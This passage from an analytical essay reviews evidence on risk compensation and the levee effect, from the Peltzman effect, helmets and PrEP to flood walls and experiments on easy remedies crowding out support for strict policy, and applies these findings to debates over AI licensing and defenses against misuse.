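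Peltzman's 1975 abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, describes the offset as "virtually complete". His data over time suggested fewer deaths among car occupants but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. If so, drivers had passed some of their risk on to people without seat belts or padding. But this pattern did not appear in his cross-section data, which compare places at a single time. He put the conclusion more cautiously in a companion monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), whose abstract says the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

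The weak point is the estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. If it is too low, even a very effective rule will seem useless. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and cited other data in which the standards reduced deaths. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that reasonable changes to this kind of model greatly alter its results. Its own analysis implied that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

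Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the basic theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the response.

### Partial, full and more than full offset

The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans suggested a simple scale for the size of this effect in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). The actual safety gain equals the gain engineers expect times (1 + f), where f measures how people respond. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20 percent. If drivers change nothing, f is 0 and deaths fall as expected. If f is −0.5, the offset is partial and deaths fall by 10 percent. At −1 the offset is full and deaths don't fall. At −1.5 it is more than full, and deaths rise by 10 percent. f can also be positive, for instance if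 buckling a seat belt reminds people that they could crash and they drive more carefully.

Peltzman's result amounts to an f of about −1. The studies Evans reviewed fall all along the scale. In one experiment, drivers in a stationary car had to decide when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming one. Better acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. For laws that require people to wear seat belts, Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, which means drivers hardly responded.

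Painted crosswalks had a worse result. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate was still about twice as high after adjusting for that. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safer without making drivers correspondingly more careful.

Full offset, by contrast, doesn't require any mistake. LibreTexts gives a model in which a driver chooses an accident risk x, and the driving intensity this allows is Sx, where S is the safety of the car. The driver wants high intensity and low risk, so he maximizes (1 − x)Sx, which is largest at x = 0.5 whatever S is. If S doubles, he doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50 percent, rather than halving as an engineer would expect. The model uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable. With other preferences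 the offset would be partial, so we need data to know how large it is.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that full offset was a general law. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers have a target level of risk per hour on the road and adjust their driving to maintain it. If a car or road becomes safer, they drive more dangerously until the risk returns to that level.

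Evans thinks the accident record refutes this theory beyond doubt. In the United States, deaths per mile were over 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988, and over 800 percent higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstates. Converting miles to hours could not plausibly remove such large differences. Drivers also face far more danger at intersections than between them, and could not even out the two if they tried. Evans complains that the theory's defenders kept reinterpreting it until it made no testable predictions. Drivers may still hold some inner feeling of risk constant, but accident figures can't show whether they do. Peltzman's theory doesn't have this problem, because it assumes only that drivers weigh safety against other things they want.

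### Later studies of cars

Peltzman used national totals, which can't show who bought the safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used records of 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many to one with antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

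For airbags, this is weak evidence. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so we would expect the collision rate to stay the same if drivers hadn't changed how they drove. The finding on injuries rests on only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to reliably detect the 20 percent reduction that government engineers had predicted. The finding on antilock brakes is more informative, and it fits an earlier experiment that Evans describes. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers cars with or without antilock brakes, and the two groups had about the same number of crashes. Drivers with antilock brakes seem to have taken less care on snow and ice. But their extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans counts this as offsetting only part of the brakes' safety benefit.

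Two of the researchers behind the Washington study have since found clear safety gains from driver-assistance systems, which use AI to brake automatically or to warn drivers who drift out of their lane. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) covered every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and compared versions of the same model with and without the systems. Cars with them had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents, 11 percent fewer accidents involving other vehicles, and about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. For fatal accidents involving several vehicles, the estimate was close to zero, but the true effect could be anything from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. These results come from real roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took. They can't show how much of the safety benefit those risks cancelled, but for most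 kinds of accident it was clearly not all of it.

An Israeli study, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023), looked at drivers' behavior more directly. It matched 132,901 speeding tickets from 2018 to the country's 2.6 million private cars, grouped into 6,318 models. It examined three systems that warn drivers about leaving a lane, following too closely, or approaching a pedestrian. Its estimates imply that models with a given system got about 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets than comparable models without it. The association held only for drivers prone to breaking rules, as measured by parking tickets.

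Vertlib and colleagues compared car models rather than following drivers over time, so they can't rule out that people who like to speed buy better-equipped cars. Even if the systems did cause the speeding, the Israeli and Texan results are compatible, because drivers could go somewhat faster and still crash less often.

### Helmets

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports that people wearing helmets took more risks in a computer game, where a helmet couldn't protect them. The researchers told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study, and mounted the tracker on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for the rest. Participants then pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but each balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, wiping out that round's earnings. On balloons that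 didn't burst, the helmet group averaged 40.4 pumps and the cap group 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences.

A helmet can't protect anyone from a bursting cartoon balloon, so the extra risk-taking wasn't a reasoned response to being safer. Gamble and Walker speculate that the helmet unconsciously made people think of protection. They compare this to social priming, an area of psychology in which other laboratories have often failed to reproduce well-known results. One experiment with 80 people isn't enough to establish such a surprising effect. Taking more risk also wasn't necessarily a bad choice in the game. If every bursting point was equally likely, the most profitable plan was to stop at 64 pumps, and the people in helmets came closer to that.

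Experiments with actual cycling had different results. In downhill tests that Gamble and Walker discuss, people who normally wore helmets rode more cautiously without one, but people who normally didn't wear one did not speed up when they put one on. Vertlib and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found that helmets reduced injuries and found little evidence of any harmful effect.

### Masks, vaccines and PrEP

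Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that masks would create a false sense of security and make people careless about keeping their distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments, people kept the same distance or more when they or others wore masks.

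The field results should count for more than the laboratory ones because they come from everyday settings. One of the laboratory experiments also suggests that the others may be misleading. It measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't involved at all. People stood about that far from someone in a mask and farther from someone without one. Comparing only the masked and unmasked conditions would have made this look like risk compensation.

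Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?*, argue that vaccination did have a Peltzman effect in Taiwan. They surveyed 462 people early in 2022, when the country had few cases, and 505 others during its first large outbreak that May and June. In the second survey, people with more favorable views of the vaccines worried less about COVID, and people who worried less were less willing to take precautions such as wearing masks. In the first survey, views of the vaccines were not significantly linked to worry.

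So reassurance may have influenced some people, but it doesn't explain why willingness to take precautions fell between the surveys, because worry rose over the same period and views of the vaccines barely changed. Something else must have outweighed the extra worry, perhaps fatigue with the rules. Yang and colleagues asked about attitudes and intentions but did not observe whether anyone wore a mask.

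The dispute over PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis) is partly about what counts as risk compensation. People without HIV take this medication to avoid infection. It works very well against HIV but doesn't protect against syphilis or other sexually transmitted infections, whereas condoms help prevent all of them. In 2015 some critics argued that officials deciding whether to provide PrEP had to weigh the HIV infections it would prevent against a possible rise in these other infections if people used condoms less.

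Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, want researchers to stop applying the idea of risk compensation to PrEP. They accept that some users now use condoms less, though perhaps only those who were already having sex without them. In interviews with 41 people in one PrEP study, about half reported taking more risks. But Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that the proper test is whether changes in behavior cancel the protection against HIV, and they find no evidence that this has happened with PrEP or earlier measures. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections were already rising before PrEP, and doctors find more cases among PrEP users because they are tested more often.

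A decisive trial would be unethical because it would need one group to believe the drug protected them and another to believe it did not. Judging by the existing evidence, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Rojas Castro and colleagues make a good case that riskier behavior cancels out far less than all of PrEP's protection against HIV. That doesn't refute the critics' worry about other infections, because someone who stops using condoms loses protection that PrEP doesn't replace. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse HIV is than those infections, and on what users gain in intimacy and freedom from fear.

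### When people compensate a lot

Compensation looks largest in motor racing. NASCAR, which runs American stock car races, required its drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. In a 2010 study quoted by the Fraser Institute, the economists Adam Pope and Robert Tollison found that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious driver injuries, while the number of accidents per race rose. The offset was therefore small when measured by serious injuries to drivers, and looks large only if we count crashes.

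Racing drivers have unusually good reasons to respond to protective gear. They know what they are wearing, they can win by going slightly faster, and they decide how closely to follow and when to overtake. They also face a real risk of crashing. Evans reports that, per mile driven, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers.

Most of the other results fit these conditions reasonably well. Gamble and Walker quote a rule from Hedlund, an injury researcher, that people won't compensate for a safety measure they don't know about. Evans knows of no case in which road users measurably responded to a change they couldn't see, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. He expects the largest responses to changes drivers can feel, such as better brakes or tires, because they can immediately use these to drive faster. A seat belt is visible too, but it matters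 only in a crash, which most drivers consider unlikely.

In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson recalls slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 when his young daughter took off her seat belt to get a book.

These conditions come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so they are a rough guide at best. They are also better at predicting how strongly people respond than how much harm follows. For example, pedestrians at painted crosswalks could gain only a few seconds by taking more risk, but they ended up in more danger because they overestimated how much the paint protected them.

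An AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in some ways like a racing driver. It knows what safeguards it has, it profits from moving faster, and it controls the decision. Members of the public are in a different position. Their closest parallel in these studies may be people who don't take PrEP. Rojas Castro and colleagues discuss an idea from PrEP research that these people might also become less careful because they hear that HIV is easier to avoid, but say this needs more research. Even these people would be making choices about their own sex lives.

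A driver who speeds up arrives sooner but is more likely to crash on that trip. Voters get no such benefit when they stop supporting licenses for AI developers, and their own risk from AI misuse stays almost unchanged. They therefore lack the main reason drivers have to take more risks when better protected.

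## Whether flood walls draw people into danger

Flood walls resemble most defenses against AI misuse more closely than car safety devices do, because governments and companies provide those defenses to many people at once. A government usually builds a flood wall, which protects a whole town, while a seat belt protects one person. People who build houses because of the wall also can't easily undo that decision, whereas a driver who takes more risks because of a seat belt can slow down on the next trip.

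### How the levee effect works

The American geographer Gilbert White raised the problem in his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, which the University of Chicago published in 1945. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which has built many of the country's levees (embankments that hold back rivers), credits White with showing that flood works can increase damage when people develop land they think is safe. White later led a study of building in urban floodplains. According to Resources for the Future's *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, his group found that average yearly flood losses kept rising after 1936, despite $4 billion spent on flood control over 21 years. This doesn't show that flood works caused the increase, since growing cities would probably have spread onto floodplains anyway.

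The geographer Graham Tobin named the levee effect in 1995. In his definition, quoted in *Nine Fallacies of Floods* (Pielke, 1999), residents come to believe that the levee has ended all flooding, so they stop preparing for floods and build more on the land behind it. If the levee then fails, losses can be higher than they would have been without it. Tobin had in mind the summer of 1993, when about 70 percent of levees in the upper Midwest failed (*The Levee Love Affair*, Tobin, 1995).

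A levee that can hold back a "100-year flood" also keeps out smaller floods, so the people behind it lose the regular reminders that they live on a floodplain. The term "100-year flood" misleads many people. It means a flood with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any given year, and Pielke points out that the chance of at least one such flood over 30 years is about 26 percent.

A hypothetical town illustrates how much new building it takes to cancel a levee's benefit. Suppose the town has 100 houses and faces a 10 percent chance each year of a small flood that does 1 unit of damage per house, and a 1 percent chance of a large one that does 10. Average annual damage is 20 units, half from each kind of flood. A levee that stops only the small floods cuts this to 10. If the town then grows to 150 houses, the average rises to 15, still below the original 20, but a large flood would do 1,500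 units of damage instead of 1,000. The average returns to 20 only if the town doubles in size, or if it grows less but people also stop preparing for floods.

Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, extended the idea beyond walls. He argued that the US government, by trying to make hazardous areas safer, had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses. This "safe development paradox" covers flood insurance and building codes as well as levees, since insurance and codes can also make a dangerous place seem fit to build on. Burby also described a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting vulnerability even though their own citizens suffer most in a disaster. He thought comprehensive local planning could reduce losses despite both paradoxes.

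### Evidence from Bangladesh and Europe

In 1964, new levees went up around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. Six years later, a cyclone pushed water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people. This fits the levee effect, but a single disaster can't show how many people would have lived there, or died, without the levees.

The Jamuna River, also in Bangladesh, allows a better comparison. Since the 1960s the west bank has had a levee, stronger in some places than in others, while the east bank has had none. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (Ferdous, Wesselink and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the levee effect, known from rich countries, also occurs in a poor one. Population density has grown faster on the protected side. In Shahjadpur, on the west bank, it has risen by about 22 people per square kilometer each year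 over the past few decades, compared with 10 in Nagarpur on the east bank.

When the river reached a record height in 2017, the flood killed about 3 people per 100,000 in a protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in an unprotected one, although it covered similar shares of the land on both sides. In two towns on the west bank, the death rate was 2 per 100,000 where the levee was stronger and 1 per 100,000 where it was weaker.

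These death rates are in the direction the levee effect predicts, but given the populations of the four places, they amount to only about nine deaths. Two or three more or fewer could have reversed either comparison. The places also differ in literacy and other ways that might affect survival. The Jamuna evidence is therefore fairly good on where people settled but weak on whether they were less prepared.

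*The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) directly simulates how households across the European Union prepare for floods up to 2050. In its model, regional governments compare costs and benefits to decide whether to raise dikes. "Reactive" governments do this only after a flood, and "proactive" ones do it every six years. Households decide whether to flood-proof existing homes or elevate new ones. They overestimate the chance of a flood just after one, and increasingly underestimate it as years pass without one.

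With proactive governments, average yearly damage to homes in 2050 is about €4.5 billion, compared with €10 billion with reactive ones. But the average share of residential buildings with their own protection falls from 39 to 36 percent, and in the quarter of regions with the least protection it falls from 16 to 11 percent. Extreme floods also do more damage, by an average of 4.4 percent for a 100-year flood and 8.6 percent for a 1,000-year flood. In some regions the increase is 30 percent or more.

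The yearly average includes the extreme floods, weighted by their probability. The dikes are a large net benefit by that measure, even though they make the worst floods worse. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more a society minds one huge loss than many small ones. The model leaves out deaths and most indirect losses, such as distant factories closing because a supplier is flooded. These could count heavily against the dikes in an extreme flood.

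Haer and colleagues' model can't show whether real households take fewer precautions behind a flood wall, because its simulated households take the chance of a flood into account by design. It does estimate the size of the effect, which is modest, with about 92 percent of household protection remaining. Insurance discounts or tax breaks could be a remedy. If they led households to act as if they judged the risk correctly, proactive governments would reduce the damage from extreme floods too, by a median of 14 percent for a 500-year flood. That is an upper limit, since no real incentive would work on everyone.

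### How far to trust the case studies

Most of the evidence comes from studies of particular places. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 of them in *When risk reduction backfires*. They judged that 69.6 percent gave conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the wider paradox, and that 5.4 percent showed it to be absent or mitigated. Of the 40 studies in a 2024 review, 30 supported the effect, one contradicted it, two were inconclusive, and seven mentioned it without testing it directly.

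The study that contradicted it concerned people living below a dam in Brisbane. They remembered earlier floods, did not feel safe, and kept taking precautions. In one of the inconclusive cases, residents of a protected area thought the risk was low but showed no sign of being less prepared, judging by their insurance and emergency plans. This suggests that feeling safer doesn't always lead people to take fewer precautions.

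The figure of 69.6 percent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fusinato and colleagues themselves warn that growth behind a wall can't confirm the effect, because the newcomers may be well prepared. A lack of growth wouldn't refute it either, since the people already there may have stopped preparing. But 24 of the 56 studies (42.9 percent) examined only exposure, meaning the people and property in a flood's path. Only the other 32 examined anything else, so at least 7 of the 39 "conclusive" studies must rest on exposure alone, and as many as 24 might. Over two thirds of the papers from 2024 and 2025 examined only exposure.

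The way reviewers find studies probably also favors positive results. For a separate review of 42 articles, *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*, Breen, Kebede and König (2022) searched for the phrases "safe development paradox", "levee effect" and "safety dilemma", and included only peer-reviewed work in English. Researchers who study a town behind a levee and find no levee effect have little reason to use any of those phrases, and may have trouble publishing. We therefore can't infer what share of levees cause the effect from the share of papers about it that support it.

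Breen and colleagues also cite figures that give reason for caution about the total size of the effect. From 1970 to 2010, the population of areas at risk from river floods fell slightly in North America, Europe and Australasia, while the population at risk on coasts grew. Levees may still have drawn people to particular stretches of river in these regions.

Development can also lead to flood walls. Officials who weigh costs against benefits will build walls where there is a lot to protect or where they expect growth. If a town that was going to grow anyway got a levee, its growth would look like evidence of the levee effect.

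Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, handled this problem better than most. They compared neighborhoods just inside and just outside the areas protected by levees built after the US Flood Control Act of 1936, following them over several decades. The neighborhoods that got levees started with lower house prices and fewer people, so officials had not simply picked places that were already thriving, though they may have picked places with room to grow.

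House prices then rose on the protected side relative to the other side. Population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. The share of Black residents fell in protected areas. This unusually careful study therefore supports one part of the levee effect, an increase in the value of property at risk, but leaves it unclear whether more people moved in.

### When people build because they expect a wall

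People may also build on a floodplain before there is any wall, because they expect the government to protect them later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) give this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They suppose that an empty floodplain is best for society, but that once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them.

Suppose 100 families would each gain 3 units from living by the river, but floods would do 5 units of damage to each. A levee that stops the floods costs 400 units. If the families believed that the government would never build one, they would stay away, and society would lose nothing. But if all 100 move in, a levee prevents 500 units of damage for 400, so the government builds it. Society then spends 400 units for a total gain of 300, a net loss of 100.

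The government wouldn't spend 400 to protect a single family from a loss of 5. Protection is worth its cost only if more than 80 families build, which is why Kydland and Prescott write about a rational person who expects others to build too. The families in the example correctly predict what the government will do, so they don't have a false sense of security.

The government's mistake is to rely on a promise not to build the levee, because everyone knows it would be foolish to keep that promise once the houses are up. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a law against building houses on the flood plain. Such a law has to withstand pressure from people who want to build. In the United States, local governments mostly control land use, while the federal government pays for many of the levees, so a town that allows building gains taxpayers and leaves much of the cost to others.

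In simulations that Ouazad and Kahn ran using their data, a planner who could commit to a long-term policy would build some levees and then let them gradually decay, because promising to maintain them would attract more people. If the planner instead decided afresh in each period, the levee system would be much larger, and three to four times as many people would move into the floodplain.

The same problem could arise with AI. A company might publish a model's weights expecting that once thousands of businesses depend on the model, the government will pay for defenses instead of trying to suppress it. The government couldn't credibly threaten to let the company and its customers bear the consequences, because misuse would harm everyone else too. The prospect of defenses would then weaken restraint before anyone had built them or felt safer because of them. Requiring a license before release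 would serve the same purpose as the law against houses.

### Flood walls and the first claim

For the first claim, the wall represents a defense such as faster software patching, and limits on building represent restrictions on AI. The closest parallel is in parts of the United States, where officials have written looser rules into law for new houses behind levees than for those on unprotected floodplains. Builders behind a levee often don't have to raise houses above flood level.

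Some loosening of the requirement to elevate new houses makes sense, because a house behind a sound levee floods less often. Dropping the requirement altogether assumes the levee will never fail, and is probably excessive compensation wherever elevating a new house is cheap compared with flood damage.

The parallel is weaker for public opinion, because studies of floodplains mostly measure what people build and how they prepare, not whether they support limits on building. The parallel between property developers and AI companies is closer. Researchers at UC Davis criticize the levee at Natomas, in California, because it was built around largely undeveloped land and billions of dollars of construction followed. They argue that developers and the local tax base benefited, while residents and taxpayers were left with the remaining risk. They think a levee does make sense for downtown Sacramento,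 where valuable buildings already stood close together.

### Flood walls and the second claim

For the second claim, the flood wall stands for an AI restriction, as Kapoor and Narayanan's dam does. The drop in household protection from 39 to 36 percent in Haer and colleagues' model is the closest thing to an estimate of how much a restriction might displace defense, and it suggests a mild effect. But the model covers households that pay for their own protection and suffer their own losses, while many defenses against AI misuse, such as vaccine research and disease surveillance, depend on government budgets.

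Flood maps are a closer parallel because they involve a restriction. US rules require many owners inside the 100-year floodplain to buy insurance and meet strict building standards, but require neither just outside it. In *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, an article from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, the geospatial researcher Georgina Sanchez argues that this makes land just outside the floodplain look safe, so building clusters there. She and her colleagues found that up to 24 percent of US development lies within 250 meters of a 100-year floodplain.

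That figure doesn't show how much of the building the line caused, since people like living near water and would have built there without any map. But the mechanism is plausible and could apply to AI. If a law required licenses only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, hospitals and banks might assume that models below the threshold were harmless.

Restrictions on AI differ from flood walls in two other ways. First, they can hinder other defenses. The export order of June 2026 took a tool away from the people who were fixing software, whereas a flood wall doesn't stop anyone from raising a house. Second, a wall usually holds until the day it fails, but Toner expects AI restrictions to weaken gradually, which would give defenders more warning than people behind a levee get.

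### Floods don't adapt

The largest difference between floods and AI misuse, which affects both claims, is that the danger in AI misuse comes from people who study the defenses and look for ways around them. Kydland and Prescott wrote that economic planning is not "a game against nature", because people anticipate what the government will do. In a floodplain, this applies to the residents but not to the river.

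Attackers can adapt to a defense, which makes it riskier to loosen restrictions. Rivers change as the climate warms and people build upstream, but usually slowly, so a levee that stops 99 percent of floods this year will probably stop about the same share in ten years. An equally effective software defense may stop far fewer attacks once attackers have learned how it works. Even if officials judge the defense correctly and relax the rules by the right amount, the rules could be too loose a year later.

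Concentrating valuable things behind a defense is also more dangerous when the threat is an attacker rather than a flood. Building more houses behind a levee doesn't make a flood more likely, but storing more patient records on one hospital network makes it a better target. Levees can worsen flooding elsewhere, as Tobin notes, because they displace water. A strong defense can likewise divert attackers, who, unlike water, can deliberately seek out whoever has the weakest defense.

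In one respect, though, adaptive attackers make complacency less likely. A levee stops the small floods that would have kept people alert, but criminals keep trying to break into computer systems, and security staff see many of the failed attempts. Attempts to release an engineered pathogen are much rarer, so after ten years without a successful attack, officials might not know whether the defenses had worked, the restrictions had worked, or nobody had tried.

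## Experiments on whether an easy remedy reduces support for a strict one

Researchers in psychology, economics and law have run experiments to test whether people who feel protected would stop supporting a strict rule, which studies of drivers and floodplains don't show. They tell some participants about an easy remedy for a problem, or let them choose one, and then ask about a stricter one. Most of these experiments concern the environment, where the easy remedy might be a company's pledge to reduce waste and the strict one a tax or a ban.

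### A green energy default and a carbon tax

A nudge is a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. According to Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, behavioral economists had argued for a decade about whether nudges reduce support for stronger policies, but the three researchers could find no evidence for either side. They ran six studies in 2017 and 2018 and published them in 2019. Their nudge was a green energy default, under which the government would require large electricity companies to enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stricter policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

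In Study 1A, 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about both policies and then imagined they were policymakers. One group could impose the tax or do nothing. The other could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. In the first group, 70 percent chose the tax. In the second, 55 percent chose it, alone or with the default.

Both groups had read about the default, so learning that it existed can't explain the difference. In the first group, rejecting the tax meant doing nothing about climate change, so some people may have chosen the tax just to do something. A legislator who can point to a software patching program is in much the same position as the second group, because rejecting a license requirement no longer means doing nothing about AI misuse.

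The table gives the main results of all six studies. For Studies 1A to 2, it compares people who could not choose the default with people who could. For Studies 3A to 4, it compares people who decided on the strict policy first with people who decided on the default first.

| Study | Strict policy | Support without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | Statistically significant? |
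|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 1B, tax described mildly | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B, costs stressed | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2, green default | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 2, pension default | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% | No |
| 3A | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3A, pension default | Larger Social Security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 3B, policy school alumni | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
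| 3B, alumni, pension default | Larger Social Security | 64% | 54% | No |
| 4 | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

Study 1B repeated the first experiment with 800 people and got a weaker result. Support fell by about eight points whether the researchers described the tax mildly or stressed that it would make heating, transport and other things more expensive. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own, though an analysis combining them did find an effect.

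Study 2 tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Some participants could combine the tax with a default that enrolled workers in a pension plan, which did not affect support for the tax. The green default, by contrast, cut support from 45 to 26 percent. That is more than twice the fall in Study 1B, although both comparisons used the same default and stressed the same costs. The effect therefore seems fairly reliable in direction but not in size.

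Study 3A varied the order in which people decided on the two policies. Deciding on the default first reduced support for the tax, but deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the default. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein take this as evidence that order alone can't explain their results. It is only partial evidence, because people easily support a policy that costs them almost nothing, whatever they decided on before it. Outside climate policy, the same study found that a pension default reduced support for expanding Social Security.

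The participants in Study 3B were 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points when they decided on the default first. For Social Security, the fall was significant only among alumni with policymaking experience. On average, the alumni rated both defaults as more effective than the stricter policies. Officials' greater knowledge may therefore not protect them from the effect seen in voters.

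### Telling people how little the default does

By then, the researchers worried that documenting the problem without offering a solution might do more harm than good, since they didn't think the world would be better without nudges. They added Study 4, with 757 participants, to look for a solution. Support for the tax fell from 70 to 60 percent when participants decided on the default first, a difference just short of statistical significance.

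Another group also decided on the default first, but read that the policy would have very little impact because such defaults shift only a fraction of people to green energy and household electricity causes a small part of emissions. In this group, 72 percent supported the tax. Support for the default was 79 percent, barely below the 82 percent among those who had not read this.

The result suggests that part of the crowding out came from overrating the easy remedy. People who read about the default's small impact rated its effectiveness 2.4 out of 5 on average, while those who did not rated it 3.1. In the worked example's terms, the information brought people's estimate of d closer to its true value. A remedy with very little impact justifies very little loosening, so the fall in support for the strict remedy among uninformed participants looks more like excessive compensation than rational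 offsetting.

Overrating the default probably doesn't fully explain the lower support for the tax. Another group read that the government could use the revenue from a carbon tax to lower other taxes. In this group, 73 percent supported the tax, even though the group rated the default as highly as the uninformed group did. Across the studies, even people who knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to choose it when the default was available. Some participants seem to have wanted a way to avoid the cost of the tax.

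Study 4 also leaves some doubt about how the two messages worked. News of lower taxes might have raised support for a carbon tax just as much without any mention of a default. People who read that the default would achieve very little may have taken this as a hint to choose the tax.

Information can also fail to change support. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, gave German property owners detailed information about a 2023 law that phases out fossil fuel heating. The owners learned the facts, but their support for the policy did not change significantly. This doesn't contradict Study 4, because the information was about the strict policy, not an easier alternative. But it suggests that disclosure may have little effect once an issue has become a political fight.

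Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, recommends presenting easy remedies as steps toward a larger goal. That could help maintain support for stricter measures without calling the easy remedy weak.

### When companies act first

Companies can also offer the easy remedy themselves by voluntarily limiting what they do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argue that firms can use modest voluntary programs to head off much stricter laws. They ran experiments with voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached through the conservation group Audubon. News of a voluntary program reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups.

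The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In their 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues had made the stronger claim that it appeared only when nearly all companies took part. This makes sense, because a law is still needed to reach companies that stay out. Some of the fall in support may also have been reasonable, since a program that covers every company prevents more harm. The experiments therefore don't establish that people relaxed their demands too much.

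Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced they were adopting a practice, public support for a law requiring it could rise rather than fall, though the effect depended on people's politics. Their two studies looked at practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The announcement may have drawn attention to a problem that people had not thought needed regulating.

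These findings conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and colleagues tested whether a modest program reduces demand for a much stricter policy, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require every company to do what some already did. A ban on cages looks practical if McDonald's stops buying eggs from caged hens, but a promise to use slightly larger cages might make the ban look unnecessary.

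Voluntary commitments by AI developers could likewise raise or lower support for a law, depending on what the law requires. A company that tests its models before release makes a law requiring such tests look practical, but it may also weaken the case for licensing.

More recent experiments suggest that both effects are small. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two studies with more than 2,800 Americans, using real company pledges. In the first, some participants learned about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, which had no significant effect on their support for laws requiring a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges improved Coca-Cola's image but did not make the company better at persuading people to support or oppose such a law.

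The second study was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose this topic because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on it, and because people were less likely to have fixed opinions about it. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce use of the insecticides. Their support for regulation was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

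That small total effect seems to combine two opposing ones. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. If the two effects do offset each other, the net effect could vary from case to case. For example, an AI company that promotes its defensive work while lobbying against a licensing bill would reassure people that the problem is being fixed without suggesting that the industry accepts regulation.

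Kim and colleagues also tried to reproduce the earlier finding about industry-wide programs. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant. Participants were asked about regulation more than once, and some may have repeated an earlier answer to seem consistent, but a large effect should still have been easier to find.

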